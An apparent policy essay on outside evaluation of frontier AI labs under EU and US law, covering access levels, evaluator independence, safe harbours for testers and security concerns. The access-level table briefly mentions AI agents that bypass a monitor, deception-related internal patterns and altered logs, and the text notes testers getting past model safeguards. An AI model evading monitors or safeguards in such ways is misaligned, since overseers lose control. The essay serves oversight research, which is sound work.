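The earlier model of candour assumed that mandated access cuts the risk of losing access from 10% to 1%, which lowered the credibility an evaluator needs from 4 units to 0.4. Suppose instead that the lab can't expel a critical evaluator, but there is a 10% chance that it responds by providing data worth half as much, so the evaluator would lose 2 of its 4 units of future access. If outsiders still have a 10% chance of discovering a softened finding, candour is the better choice only when the evaluator's credibility is worth more than 2 units (0.1 × 2 / 0.1). A law that leaves data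 quality to the lab would therefore provide only part of the protection assumed in the earlier model.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly outside audits, and lets them choose the auditor. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round. The law's right of access for researchers didn't prevent X from doing this. Bekavac and Palmieri also found that auditors had mostly checked whether procedures existed.

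### From ChatGPT to AI models

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers should then be able to request data on topics such as how ChatGPT affects elections or children. But the Digital Services Act regulates the service that people use, so it is poorly suited to examining an unreleased model or checking whether OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour by its internal AI agents.

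Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the company complies with the Act when the information already gathered isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

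The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and source code but leaves the details to later rules. A draft appeared in March 2026, and the final version is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Depending on what the evaluation requires, the Commission can demand:

- the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
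- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs
- every level of access that the company's own employees have, and potentially more.

The Commission decides what access is appropriate, and the lab must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. It can also order the lab to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators tested. These powers go beyond what Altman promised evaluators and what OpenAI's embedded pilot gave them.

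The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It is uncertain whether the Commission has used them yet. The provisions on access and experts don't require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way without outsiders knowing.

### Who counts as an independent expert

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, which addresses the risk that an expert becomes dependent on the Commission too.

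In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) criticised the draft as weaker than the rules for experts on medicines and food. The EU's medicines agency checks for industry employment in the past three years, and the EU's food safety authority asks about interests over the past five. Uuk also objected that the draft required no declaration of interests and did not cover ties such as research funding and free computing power.

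The final rules require a declaration and let the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. The reference to "resources" may cover free computing power. But the Commission still only has to consider past ties, and the rules on experts don't stop an expert from taking a job at a lab immediately afterwards. Uuk had recommended a 12-month ban, but also wanted a lenient period until August 2028 for people coming from the labs, because so few others have the necessary skills.

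Labs can submit objections to an expert but can't veto one. This comes close to assignment, since a public body chooses the evaluator and the lab must admit them. But the experts aren't free to publish everything they find. They must keep confidential information secret, and Uuk noted that the draft didn't require the Commission to publish any results. METR can at least tell readers that Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence, while an expert working for the Commission might have seen more evidence but be able to disclose less.

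### The Code of Practice

Most outside evaluations in the EU will probably take place under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any of their models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to testing those models themselves.

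The Code defines "qualified" as having expertise in the relevant risk, adequate information security and a commitment to protect confidential information. A lab can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

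Both exceptions are reasonable. Repeating a full evaluation for every small update would waste scarce experts' time, and a company can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the lab makes the initial decision about whether an exception applies, and it also chooses the evaluator. The Code therefore leaves room for labs to shop for lenient evaluators, as issuers have shopped for favourable credit ratings.

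The Code's guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations may be its most useful number. By comparison, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

### How deep should access go?

The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to fill this gap, based on what evaluators can do with the model, what the lab tells them and how long they have. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much confidence an audit of the whole company can justify. The table's examples for the assurance levels are illustrative, and all concern a lab's claim that it monitors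 every AI agent it uses internally.

| Level | What it involves | Something an evaluator could detect |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, sometimes with reasoning traces or a version that doesn't refuse | A model that knows how to do something dangerous but normally refuses |
| AL2 | Some internal signals, and further training of the model on the evaluator's own data | A dangerous skill that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
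| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings | Internal patterns associated with lying, even when the answer looks honest |
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The monitor misses planted misbehaviour in one system |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a view of the whole company | Staff interviews reveal a team whose agents bypass the monitor |
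| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Raw logs show gaps that the company's summaries left out |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The company altered the logs before the audit |

AL2 access lets an evaluator measure the probability of rare answers that AL1 testing would probably miss. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of text and multiply these to get the probability of that exact answer. The evaluator still has to know which answer to look for, and a model could express the same dangerous content in many other ways.

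*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, so a law that required the highest level of assurance couldn't deliver it today.

The two scales also measure different things. An evaluator could have complete access to one model (AL3) and learn nothing about whether the company follows its own safety rules. Neither scale measures who can take the access away. METR's access to Anthropic's internal tools might score well on depth, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

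### The United States

US state laws mostly require labs to disclose information rather than give outsiders access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires published safety plans and incident reports. As signed, neither law gives evaluators a right to examine a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

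Federal access to models is nominally voluntary. In June 2026 an executive order called for a framework under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A lab that knows the government can pull its models has a strong reason to cooperate, so the government may not need a formal right of access. Private evaluators get nothing from this arrangement. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

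In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, but this doesn't give those evaluators a right of access either. An evaluator that a lab turns away can't enforce the pledge.

Several bills in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would make developers take part in a government testing programme before deploying advanced models, and fine those that don't comply at least $1 million a day. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, though members can reintroduce them.

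Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Dropping licences would make it easier for new evaluators to enter a field that has too few. But a public body can revoke the licence of an evaluator that always finds what its client wants, so dropping licences also removes one defence against labs shopping for lenient evaluators. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a section that would override some state laws.

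### Protecting testers who have no agreement

Many people test released models without asking the lab, but the lab can still close their accounts or sue them. Labs' terms of service often forbid trying to get around safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. The image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model would reproduce scenes from well-known films.

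*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two commitments for AI companies. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour). To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, a university or other trusted body could decide who qualifies, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions.

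*Frontier AI Auditing* supports safe harbours for testers and auditors who follow established good practice. The condition is there because a criminal could also claim to be testing a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The condition would need careful wording, because a lab could use a vague requirement to argue afterwards that an embarrassing test had broken the rules.

Changing copyright law alone would do little. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, partly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms. A useful law would therefore have to limit what companies can put in their terms of service or how they enforce them. The Commission's decision against X did this for scraping.

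The EU's Code of Practice offers the most concrete protection so far. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing. Evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing private data or endangering public safety. They must also follow the lab's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The protection covers only the evaluators each lab selects, using criteria it publishes.

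### Governments have money but not always access

Evaluators that depend on labs for money usually depend on them for access too, but a government evaluator can depend on them for access alone. UK AISI began in 2023 with £100 million of public money, so no lab can threaten its budget, but it relied on labs' voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading labs had not yet given it the pre-release access they had agreed to in principle.

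Cooperation improved later, but public funding still didn't secure enough testing time. UK AISI and Apollo Research had very different funding, yet both got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This supports the view that an evaluator without funding problems can still have to work on the lab's timetable, though one case can't prove that funding makes no difference to access.

The US institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that provided for access to major models before and after release. The UK government has published short, voluntary memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that are not legally binding. These public documents and announcements don't specify what an institute may publish if a company objects, so the best evidence is what the institutes have published.

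UK AISI was cautious at first. When it published test results for five models in May 2024, it replaced their names with colours, so readers could learn about the state of the technology but not which company had weak safeguards. That November, the UK and US institutes published a joint evaluation that named the model tested, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US team had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of its tests. Anthropic had released the model about four weeks earlier, so the findings reached the public too late to influence the release. In December the two institutes published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

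Voluntary agreements have allowed institutes to publish some unflattering results about named models, and the labs kept cooperating, much as they did with METR. But the results concerned weaknesses that the labs already expected and could work on. Neither institute used its report to tell a lab not to release its model.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that a government institute might face pressure to favor its own country's companies. CAISI, which didn't need DeepSeek's permission, reported that agents built on the company's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the US models it tested. The result may well be correct, but the US government also wanted American AI companies to beat Chinese ones. Readers would have more reason to trust the result if CAISI were equally willing to publish comparisons that made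 American labs look bad.

### Security, trade secrets and dependence on governments

Labs' strongest objection to mandated access is security. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator with partial access to a model's internal signals could work out details of its design, and that full access might let someone reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who visit several labs could also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Each additional person with deep access is another possible target for thieves.

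Evaluators can do much of this work without taking the model away. A lab can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run experiments through a restricted interface or on its premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, access only to what each person needs, and records of what evaluators do. Keeping those records conflicts with the Commission's power to switch off a lab's logging. Labs need to detect theft, but evaluators need to hide their tests from the lab. A log that the lab can read only after the evaluation, or only if someone suspects a breach, could meet both needs.

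Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator can't forget a training method. X's confidentiality claim was weak because it covered data equivalent to what the company sold to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. AI labs don't sell their training records, so their claims deserve more weight. But a law can let evaluators see a secret without letting them publish it. Bank examiners see confidential information every day, and a bank can't legally shut them out on the grounds that its information is confidential. The difficult question for AI is who decides what the public may learn afterwards.

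Evaluators who get access through the government may come to depend on it instead of on the labs. The European Commission, for example, refused a request to release a report by X, a company it regulates, on X's compliance with EU digital rules. It relied on a general presumption against disclosure. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found this to be maladministration. The Commission didn't follow her recommendation to reconsider, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

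A government may also prefer a particular result. It might favour a domestic lab, use a lab's models in its army, or want to punish a company that has criticised it. If one agency appointed every evaluator and controlled every report, evaluators would have as much reason to please that agency as they now have to please the labs.

Governments can limit this problem by giving up some control. A law could let several qualified organisations apply for access, require reasons for each refusal and let applicants challenge it in court, as the Berlin researchers did. It could also set a deadline for publishing a redacted report and let the evaluator say what the government removed, much as METR can now do when Anthropic redacts its work.
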